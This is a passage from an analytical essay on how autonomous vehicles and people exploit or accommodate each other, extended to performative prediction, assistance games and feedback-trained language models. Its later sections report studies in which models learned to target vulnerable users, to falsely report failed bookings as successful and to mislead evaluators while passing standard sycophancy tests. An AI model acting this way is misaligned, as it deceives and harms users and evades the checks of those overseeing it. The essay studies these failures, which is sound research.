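According to SFist, William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, has observed the cars more carefully and reports "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness from the vehicles". Margines said the company's data showed that the change had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

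Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. This is the main published figure, and Bindley cites it alongside a total of 100 million driverless miles. The crash figure doesn't compare the assertive software with the cautious software or measure how often either gave way.

In 2026, CNN reviewed government records, police reports, complaints and videos of hundreds of incidents. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the findings, which include failures to yield to pedestrians and close calls with cyclists. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Without a rate per mile before and after the retuning, these records can't show whether it made failures to yield more common. They also mix incidents in which the car may have driven too assertively with incidents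 in which it may have failed to recognise what was in front of it.

In the freeway incidents of November 2026, Waymo's cars failed to obey closures and police officers. They were not relying on anyone's courtesy, so the incidents are not evidence that Waymo's planner exploits it. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes a car that edged towards an opening beside highway patrol vehicles while officers were holding back traffic to clear debris. California then barred Waymo from its freeways (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and might not stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

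#### When people's expectations are out of date

Retuning also creates a risk, because people keep responding to the old policy until they learn the new one. Suppose a driver judges an AV by its record, as in the model used by Karabag and colleagues, and has seen it yield in all 20 of their encounters. An update then makes it yield only half the time. With the illustrative payoffs, pushing in is worthwhile if the driver thinks the AV yields more than 87.5% of the time. If it yields in three of the next six encounters, its record is 23 out of 26, or 88%, and the driver still pushes in.

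The driver will typically push in about seven times before the record gives them reason to wait. In three or four of those encounters, the AV will be going too, and either the driver or the AV will have to brake hard. Real drivers would probably learn faster after the first fright. But a driver who meets such an AV once a month could take half a year to adjust, and the AV's next update may arrive before then.

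## Can a car be considerate without being easy to exploit?

When a company makes its cars less cautious, people get fewer chances to push in front of them, but the cars may push in front of people more often. Some designs try to protect people by making the car's planner take into account the trouble it causes them. Others try to protect the car and its passengers by making it harder for people to rely on the car to brake.

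### Charging the car for the inconvenience it causes

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* starts with a planner that expects drivers to respond to it, like the one Sadigh and colleagues built, and adds a penalty. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest value of

C_self + λ × max(0, C_driver − C_baseline)

The symbols are:

- C_self, the car's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal;
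- C_driver, the other driver's cost if the car carries out the plan;
- C_baseline, the lowest cost the driver could have had in some comparison case;
- λ, the weight on courtesy.

The penalty covers only the extra cost, because counting all of the driver's costs would penalise the car for delays it had not caused. The penalty cannot fall below zero, so the car is not rewarded for leaving a driver better off than the baseline.

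With the merge payoffs used earlier, a ramp car that expects the lane driver to yield gains 2 by going first instead of second. The driver loses 2 compared with not meeting the car at all. The ramp car therefore lets the driver go first when λ is above 1.

In the simulated merge described earlier, the car left a larger gap as λ increased, until the driver no longer had to brake. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind the driver instead.

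The paper tests three baselines: what the driver could have done if the car had not been there, if it had helped as much as possible, or if it had carried on as before. In the merge, all three give the same result. They differ when a driver wants to turn right into the path of an AV coming from the left. With an absent or helpful car as the baseline, the AV slows down and lets the driver turn. If the baseline is a car that carries on as before, the AV goes first without a penalty, because the driver would have had to wait anyway.

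Whether an action counts as exploitation depends on the same choice of baseline. Comparing the car with its own earlier behaviour is lenient, perhaps too lenient, because the planner updates the comparison at every step. Once a car has started to push in, continuing to do so may count as no change in behaviour.

The evidence that the courteous car treats people better comes only from simulated drivers. The paper did use recordings of 153 lane changes on a California highway to test whether people drive as if they care about inconveniencing others. Adding the courtesy term brought the predicted paths much closer to the ones drivers took. But according to the paper, the courtesy weight λ is hard to set, and the value that best describes human drivers may not be right for a car.

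Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience another. In a simulation with a high λ, the car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the driver it was protecting could pass. The penalty did not count the third vehicle's delay.

### How selfish should the car be?

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested a similar idea with people. An AV and a human driver started side by side in a simulator and had to swap lanes within 100 or 200 metres. The AV's planner maximised

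α × (the AV's reward) + (1 − α) × (the driver's reward)

where α is the selfishness factor. The researchers tried six values, from 0 (only the driver's reward counts) to 1 (only the AV's reward counts). They recruited 21 people, 19 of whom had driving licences, and did not tell them that the other car was automated.

People merged fastest when α was 0.6, and significantly faster than with the fully selfish AV (p < 0.05). The AV's own merging time also varied with α (p < 0.0001). At 0.4 and 0.6, it merged at least as quickly as when it was fully selfish. The share of trials in which each failed to reach its lane follows a similar pattern:

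| Selfishness factor | Driver failed | AV failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

There were only about 54 trials at each setting, so the difference between 4.3% and 8.3% comes down to two or three trials.

An AV does better for itself when it gives some weight to the other driver's goal, and Bansal and colleagues think this is because it predicts the driver's moves better. Their planner works out the best moves for both cars and predicts that the driver will make the moves it has chosen for them. When α is 1, it therefore predicts that the driver will help the AV and ignore their own goal. Lowering α makes the AV more considerate, but it also makes this prediction more realistic, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

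The completely unselfish AV missed its lane more than half the time. It missed because its score didn't depend on reaching that lane, not because people took advantage of it. It chose at random between plans that were equally good for the human driver. People rated this AV the least considerate of all.

The study provides little evidence about whether people would learn to exploit a considerate car, because each person drove only 18 trials and the AV's selfishness changed at random from trial to trial.

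### Social value orientation

The selfishness factor is closely related to social value orientation (SVO), a psychological measure of how much weight someone puts on another person's welfare compared with their own. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several ways to measure it, including questionnaires and inference from people's decisions. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write SVO as an angle φ:

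utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

| Orientation | Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |

Their AV estimates a driver's angle by predicting how drivers with different angles would move and finding the prediction closest to the driver's actual movement. On 92 recorded merges, this reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 25% compared with a model that ignored interaction. Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the error by 5%, and using the best fixed angles reduced it by 18%, so updating the estimates during the merge accounts for only part of the improvement.

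Estimating other drivers' SVO does not in itself make an AV considerate. An AV can use the estimate to recognise when a driver is offering to let it turn, but a selfish AV can also use it to find the drivers who are easiest to cut in front of. Those drivers' protection depends on the AV's own SVO. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that designers might make the AV prosocial, or let its SVO change with the situation, for example so that it is more competitive during merges.

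Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, used SVO in the reward for a merging policy trained by reinforcement learning. The part of the reward that represents other drivers is higher when the car chooses a large gap, enters near its middle and moves at least as fast as the car behind. Poots ran 100 simulated merges at each of three settings:

| | Selfish (0°) | Prosocial (45°) | Altruistic (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
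| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges in which somebody braked hard | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Merges far from the middle of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |

This is better evidence about the effect on others than success rates alone, because it counts hard braking. The altruistic car often entered too close behind the vehicle ahead, and in four of its seven hard-braking merges the car itself had to brake hard. However, a difference of a few merges in 100 could be chance. The simulated drivers also followed fixed rules, so although some refused to cooperate, none could learn to take advantage of the car.

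Other designs change whose interests the AV considers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, balance the AV's benefits against those of vehicles on the main road. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) considers the delay each vehicle adds for everyone at a bottleneck. In *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, egoistic AVs kept moderate and heavy traffic moving better than altruistic ones and scored better on fairness, but were less safe.

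### Does a weight on human welfare make a car easier to push around?

The merge payoffs suggest that it does, slightly. Suppose an AV has to decide whether to go without knowing what the driver will do. If it also counts the driver's payoff, a crash looks worse and giving way looks better, so it needs to be surer that the driver will yield:

| AV's orientation | The AV goes if the driver's chance of yielding is above |
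|---|---|
| Egoistic | 87.5% |
| Prosocial | 91.7% |
| Altruistic | 95.8% |

A driver who wants to go first therefore needs to create less doubt about whether they will yield if the AV is prosocial than if it is egoistic. But if the driver is certain to go, even an egoistic AV is better off yielding, so making an AV egoistic does not stop people from pushing in front of it.

The courtesy term can also avoid some unnecessary yielding if it uses a suitable baseline. If the baseline is a road without the AV, the AV is penalised whenever it delays somebody, even when it has right of way. It would be penalised only for taking a driver's turn if the baseline were what right of way would have given that driver. This second baseline, which *Courteous Autonomous Cars* did not test, would let a considerate AV take its own turn, but the AV would still have to brake for a driver who ignored the rules.

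Another approach is to have AVs make room for others, so that nobody has to rely on a human driver's courtesy. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) trained altruistic AVs to make room in traffic with simulated human drivers, some of them aggressive. They found that coordination mattered more as the traffic became more aggressive. They also warn that driver models learned from traffic without AVs may not describe how people behave around AVs. The simulations test whether the AVs can cope with aggressive drivers, but not whether the AVs' altruism would make people drive more aggressively.

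### Closing the gap on drivers who cut in

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control*, designed a system to protect a car from very close cut-ins. It estimates the other driver's style from their recent movements, predicts how they would respond to each possible acceleration, and chooses the acceleration that is best for its own car. The car can speed up to close the gap if the other driver hesitates, but it yields if they keep coming.

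This is much like Sadigh's method, but the car uses its influence to keep people out. In simulations, it improved the researchers' measure of safety by up to 79.8% compared with ordinary adaptive cruise control. But it is less fair, because it refuses hesitant drivers and lets aggressive ones in. If people learned how it worked, they would have a reason to be more aggressive.

Punishing drivers in later rounds, as the car on the one-lane bridge did, would remove that reward, but only if the car met the same drivers again and recognised them.

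### Mixing cars that stop with cars that may not

Yoo and Slavkovik's *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* proposes two types of AV, one that gives priority to protecting people outside the car and one that gives priority to protecting its passengers. In their model, a pedestrian crossing illegally cannot tell which type is approaching. The AV that prioritises people outside stops if the pedestrian walks out, but the one that prioritises passengers keeps going.

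If *c* is the pedestrian's payoff for crossing first, *e* the payoff for waiting and *a* the payoff for being hit, walking out is worthwhile only when the share of AVs that stop is at least

(*e* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

With payoffs of 3 for crossing safely, 1 for waiting and −20 for being hit, a pedestrian does better by crossing only if the chance that the car will stop is above 91%. If people weigh a real collision as heavily as estimated earlier, about three AVs in a million that don't stop are enough to make them wait.

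This deterrent is dangerous because it depends on some cars being willing to hit a pedestrian. Above the threshold, the model also has an equilibrium in which pedestrians walk out in front of both types of car. If 95% of AVs stop, a pedestrian with the illustrative payoffs expects a payoff of 1.85 from walking out and 1 from waiting. Walking out is therefore the better choice, even though one attempt in 20 ends in a collision. Yoo and Slavkovik suggest keeping the share of AVs that stop just below 100%, but this deters pedestrians only if they consider being hit much worse than these payoffs assume.

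According to a footnote, the passenger-protecting AV would refuse to stop only in dilemmas where a collision is unavoidable, and would normally yield at marked crosswalks. This makes the proposal less alarming but weakens the deterrent, because pedestrians usually take advantage of an AV by stepping out while it still has room to brake.

The model also conflicts with transparency. Yoo and Slavkovik want manufacturers to advertise the ethical principles their cars follow. Publishing the overall mix of car types would be compatible with the model, but if people could recognise each type by its brand, they could step out in front of the ones that stop.

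### Keeping people guessing

A car can create similar doubt by varying its behaviour. Soni and Fox tested this with human subjects and a real AV that followed the sequential Chicken model instead of always yielding. Under the safety limits of the experiment, the model fitted pedestrians' behaviour well, but only on the assumption that they considered a collision equivalent to a fairly small loss of time. Soni and Fox suggest that people were also trying to protect their personal space.

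Coming uncomfortably close is a milder threat than a collision, so the car has to carry it out more often. Suppose going first saves a pedestrian 3 seconds, and having the car come that close is as bad as losing 10 seconds. The car then has to come that close more than 23% of the time (3/13) when pedestrians go first to make waiting the better choice. This is much safer than threatening a collision, but it means regularly frightening people, some of whom may have right of way or may not have seen the car.

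A gentler version would vary only the moment at which the car starts to slow down, as the drone described earlier varied the distance at which it backed up. This need not endanger anyone if the car always brakes in time. But a pedestrian who knows the car will always stop can still step out, so the variation deters only people who are unsure whether it will.

Varying the car's behaviour also makes it harder for everyone else to predict. *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging into Your Lane?* (Goto and Eder, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 25 drivers trusted a merging car less when it waited three seconds between signalling and braking gently than when it waited one. A car that delays at random to seem less predictable may look hesitant.

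### Hiding that the car is automated

If people target AVs because they expect them to yield, making AVs look like other cars would remove the cue. Soni and colleagues found smaller critical gaps, which Alhuraish and colleagues describe as exploitation of the AV's defensive policy. However, the experiments on appearance gave mixed results, so it is uncertain whether making AVs look like other cars would help.

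It would probably also shrink as AVs became more common. Suppose human drivers yield 73% of the time, as they did at the congested ramp in China, and AVs always yield. With the illustrative payoffs, pushing in is worthwhile when the average yielding rate is above 87.5%, which it would be once AVs made up just over half of the traffic. If people couldn't tell the cars apart, they would then push in front of human drivers too, and more than a quarter of those drivers would not yield.

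Hiding that a car is automated also takes away useful information. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of traffic incidents involving AVs in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the AV in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they had not expected. A driver who recognises the car ahead as an AV can leave extra room. Concealment would remove that warning, along with any reassurance pedestrians get from knowing that a car has detected them.

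People can also recognise an AV by the way it drives. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) told 20 people in a simulator that they would meet only each other, but half their trials were against an AV. Afterwards, 13 said they had noticed differences between the cars. The cars had different colours and the questionnaire asked about them, so people would probably notice less on a real road.

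### What efficiency scores miss

The same study shows that a merging controller can score well and still be unpleasant for other drivers to encounter. Ten pairs of people merged with each other and with an AV that used a version of Sadigh's planner. Each participant drove 40 trials wearing an eye-tracking headset and pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt.

The AV came close to human drivers on the usual measures. About 3% of the trials with the AV ended in a collision, compared with 1% of those between people, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the AV merged, it went in front about as often as a person did.

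But people spent significantly longer looking at the AV than at a human-driven car, and they felt safe less often at the end of a merge with it. Some described the AV as unpredictable or aggressive. The looking times may be less reliable because the simulator had no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads. Most participants were also students or researchers at one university. Even so, Scarì and colleagues show that an AV can burden other drivers in ways that collision rates and merging success do not measure.

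Goto and Eder found that drivers trusted a merging car more when it braked gently (0.5 m/s²) than when it braked hard (2 m/s²) to make room behind the vehicle ahead. They trusted a slow, gentle approach less when the lane was about to end. They were also more likely to refuse to let the car in if it signalled when close to their own car than when nearer the vehicle ahead. Being considerate therefore depends partly on timing and position, which a single weight on the driver's welfare may not capture.

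None of these studies tests both directions of exploitation at once. A study that did so would have to measure the burden a considerate car places on other people, while giving those people enough time and reason to take advantage of it. Bansal and colleagues varied how considerate the car was but gave people little chance to learn. Cooper and colleagues gave people time and a reason to bully the car, but did not vary how considerate it was.

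Both directions matter because the same AV led some participants in the study by Scarì and colleagues to give way more and others to push in. Of the 13 who noticed differences between the cars, seven said they became more cautious and five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead.

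## What follows for AI objectives that treat human behaviour as fixed?

Engineers who train a planner with a fixed model of human behaviour score each policy as though people will keep behaving as they did in the logs. Developers of recommendation systems and chatbots often make the same assumption, although people may behave differently once the system changes.

Let Cost(*π*, *b*) be the average cost of policy *π* when people behave according to *b*. A fixed objective chooses

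arg min over *π* of Cost(*π*, *b*₀)

where *b*₀ is the behaviour in the logs and "arg min" is the counterpart of "arg max" for the smallest value. A response-aware objective chooses

arg min over *π* of Cost(*π*, *b*(*π*))

where *b*(*π*) is the behaviour that people settle into once the system uses policy *π*.

A planner can account for how a driver will respond during one encounter but still assume that drivers' responses don't change over repeated encounters. The nested merging planner, for example, predicts that a driver will brake in the next few seconds, but it predicts the same reaction from a driver who has encountered such cars a hundred times.

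### A car that keeps yielding

Suppose that on each trip an AV has right of way at ten places where somebody could contest it by pushing in. Each contest delays the AV by 2 seconds if it yields and 3 seconds if it holds its right of way. In the logs, people contest 30% of the time, so the total delay per trip would be 6 seconds if the AV always yielded and 9 if it always held. An AV that minimises delay and treats the 30% rate as fixed will therefore yield.

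Once people learn that the AV yields, they contest its right of way 80% of the time, and it loses 16 seconds per trip. The engineers retrain the planner on the new data, but the AV goes on yielding because, at that 80% rate, it would lose 24 seconds by holding its right of way. If it did hold, however, people would contest only 30% of the time, and it would lose 9 seconds.

Better data of the same kind would not help. If people contest a share *q* of the time, the planner calculates an average delay of 20*q* seconds for yielding and 30*q* for holding, so yielding looks better for any *q* above zero. After retraining, the planner's estimate of *q* is exactly right, but it is a mistake to use the same *q* for both policies.

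A small trial could repeat the mistake. If the company made one car in twenty hold its right of way and drivers could not tell which, people would contest those cars about 80% of the time too. The trial would show a loss of 24 seconds, because the benefit appears only when enough cars hold their right of way long enough for people to notice.

Yielding would be the better choice if people contested a yielding AV less than 45% of the time, because the AV would then lose less than 9 seconds. Logs from a single policy cannot show how far the rate would rise. The 2-metre difference in cut-in gaps that Alhuraish and colleagues found cannot show this either, because it measures how closely people cut in, not how often.

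The example also counts only time. If a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, saving 7 seconds a trip justifies at most seven extra collisions per million trips. An AV that held its right of way against people who were already pushing in could easily cause more than that.

### Stable policies and optimal ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) generalise this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

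Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that arise when a model with settings *θ* is in use, and let *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) be the model's loss on a data point *z*. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution:

- a performatively stable model satisfies *θ*ₛ = arg min over *θ* of the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ);
- a performatively optimal model satisfies *θ*ₒ = arg min over *θ* of the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

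A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss after people have responded to it. For the AV, the loss is the delay:

| How people behave | Cost of yielding | Cost of holding |
|---|---|---|
| Contest 80% of the time, as they do when the AV yields | 16 s | 24 s |
| Contest 30% of the time, as they do when the AV holds | 6 s | 9 s |

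Retraining picks the policy with the lower figure within a row. Yielding has the lower figure in the first row, so it is stable. But in the long run the company can only get 16 seconds by yielding or 9 seconds by holding, so holding is optimal. Holding is not stable, because engineers who started with it and retrained on the resulting data would see 6 seconds for yielding against 9 for holding and switch to yielding. Retraining can therefore lead a company to abandon the better policy.

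Perdomo and colleagues also prove when retraining works. It converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* measures how much the data shift when the model's settings change, *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If *L* limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, every stable model lies within 2*Lε*/*γ* of an optimal one. Retraining therefore does almost as well as anticipating people's response when they respond only a little.

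The AV does not meet these conditions. If it yields a share *θ* of the time, its cost at a given contest rate is 10*q*(3 − *θ*). This is linear in *θ*, so *γ* is zero and the theorem does not guarantee that the stable policy is close to the optimal one.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a result that even a perfectly calibrated model, whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, can have a high loss. Finding the optimal policy is harder than retraining because it requires knowing how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier reinforcement learning methods for such settings all found stable policies rather than optimal ones.

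### When anticipating people becomes steering them

A performatively optimal model can gain by changing the outcome instead of predicting it well. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature *x* is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + *θx*, and the true probability is ½ + *μx* + *εθx*. The stable model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*), and the optimal one has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2 and *x* is 1, the results are:

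| Model | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads but has the smaller error, because its forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose the AV could also lunge at anyone who came near. People would contest only 5% of the time, and even if each contest then cost 4 seconds, the AV would lose 2 seconds a trip. An AV with a response-aware objective that counts only its own delay would lunge rather than calmly hold its right of way. It would avoid the mistake of always yielding, but only by frightening people, whose losses the objective leaves out.

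Engineers may introduce this problem without changing the reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learning system behaves as if it were not there, and warns that changing the training method can reveal it. A planner can't learn from old recordings that lunging changes people's habits, but it can learn this if it is trained through repeated encounters with the same people.

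### Assistance games

One approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, already accounts for people responding to the system. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out the assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot has to infer this from the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the person may therefore choose actions partly to teach the robot, and that the robot then treats those actions as deliberate hints.

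Researchers can now solve much larger assistance games. Earlier work mostly allowed about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both sides to learn near-optimal policies through repeated interaction. Both papers still assume that the human and the robot share a goal, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot.

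When several people want different things, they can gain by misleading a robot that assists them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a game in which people first choose among options to show what they like, and a robot then acts to maximise their total payoff. Someone can influence the robot by choosing an option they like less, but they have to accept that option during the demonstration. If a person loses 2 points once by doing this and gains half a point in every later round, they come out ahead only if the robot acts for more than four rounds. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that such losses can help keep people honest.

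Even without deception, a system can misread people who have adapted to it. In the AV example, drivers contest 80% of the time because they have learned that it works, not because they are in more of a hurry. If engineers ignored this learning and inferred drivers' rewards with the exponential rule that Sadigh and colleagues used, they would conclude that contesting had gone from 0.85 points worse than waiting to 1.39 points better. A considerate AV that relied on this estimate might yield even more readily, which would encourage more people to contest.

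### When a system changes what people want

The drivers in the example change their behaviour but still want a quick, safe trip. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider systems that also change people's preferences. In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. If the system scores every step by what Bob wants at the time, exposing him gives the higher total from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this kind of objective.

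Scoring every step by Bob's original preferences would protect him if he disliked the material at first. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, this scoring would tend to keep him one. Periodic retraining might not help, because Bob would express the same preference again. Like the AV's yielding, his preference would persist through retraining even though he would not otherwise have chosen it.

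Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to influence Bob over time, but it will still show people clickbait because it ignores their later loss of trust. Another objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. These examples use chosen numbers, so they show how an objective can go wrong but not how often real ones do.

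Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced somebody by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had taken no action. Influence therefore depends on a baseline, as exploitation does. Taking no action is easier to define for a chatbot than for a car in traffic, because the car affects the drivers around it even if it only holds its speed.

### Language models that learn whom to manipulate

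Companies can train chatbots on users' ratings, which creates an incentive for the model to influence those users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings from other language models playing the users.

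In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits while treating the others properly. This resembles a planner that tests drivers to find the ones who will yield. In another task, where users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

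The attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and started talking users out of booking. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently on these tests from the original model.

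The simulated profiles often described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to spot, although Williams and colleagues report the same result without that hint. A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), finds that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the environment.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. The table shows the results when they also trained the models on the audiences' comments:

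| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False or misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, but most of the increases were small. Llama's increase in the sales task amounts to about three more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products. The abstract gives relative increases, which sound larger, and it pairs some figures from different models, such as Llama's 4.9-point gain in the elections task and Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Qwen's social media result, where disinformation nearly tripled, is the clearest evidence of a trade-off. El and Zou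 also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

AI can also manipulate real people in more consequential decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Agents with a hidden aim swayed people's decisions, and those given established psychological tactics were not clearly more effective than those given only the aim. But the researchers had told these agents to manipulate people, so the trial doesn't show that models learn to do it from ratings. Closer evidence comes from a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers.

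Researchers still disagree about how much of chatbots' ordinary sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares models at successive stages of training and concludes that most sycophancy arises earlier, when models learn from general text and example answers.

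These findings are compatible, since later training can amplify a tendency it did not create. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points to another cause. Across 14 models, adding a profile that matched the user's views just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A chatbot's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to manipulate its raters.

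### People who shape what a system learns

People also change their behaviour to influence what a system learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people use a music player and gave them different descriptions of how it learned their tastes. Those told that it mainly counted "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly counted listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour in everyday life to influence recommendations. Some ignored songs they enjoyed so that the system would not play too many similar ones.

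Most of these people had adapted to the system to get better recommendations, without exploiting anyone. Still, a developer who took a skipped song as a sign of dislike would misjudge what they enjoyed.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found a similar change when people had less to gain. In five experiments, people accepted or rejected proposals for splitting small sums of money. Those who knew that their choices would train an AI acted to teach it to make fair offers, even if they would never benefit. The change persisted when they returned to the task knowing that their choices would no longer train an AI. But according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask about motives, and people may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

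Feedback can also depend on what a system did before, even if nobody is trying to manipulate the system. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog whose earlier behaviour had been bad, alright or good. They tended to reward the same final action if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. A system that treats such feedback as a fixed score for the action will misinterpret it.

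The stakes are higher in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and engineers train it to produce the kind people prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when these labellers disagree and misreport their preferences to get their way. It proves that a single strategic labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about, which gives them more influence over everything else.

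A method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* labellers delivers at most 1/*k* of the best policy's benefit, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

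Their remedy gives up perfect strategyproofness and uses the median of the labellers' estimated preferences, combined with cautious estimates. Suppose five people want a setting to be 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The average and the median are both 5. If the last person claims to want 100, the average rises to 23.2 but the median stays at 5. The method assumes that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Part of its error grows with *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of labellers and *n* is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part of the error the same.

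More recent work has not removed the problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that people can manipulate standard RLHF by exaggerating how strongly they prefer something, unless their labels reveal only which option they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that developers should assume, when designing data collection, that labellers who understand the rules may act strategically. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) develops a more robust way to learn preferences, but it assumes that the model does not affect users and labellers, which it acknowledges is rarely true in practice.

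The theorems describe what labellers could do, but not how many do it. Paid labellers may have little reason to care about the final model, but users and activists may care a great deal.

### How far the comparison with driving goes

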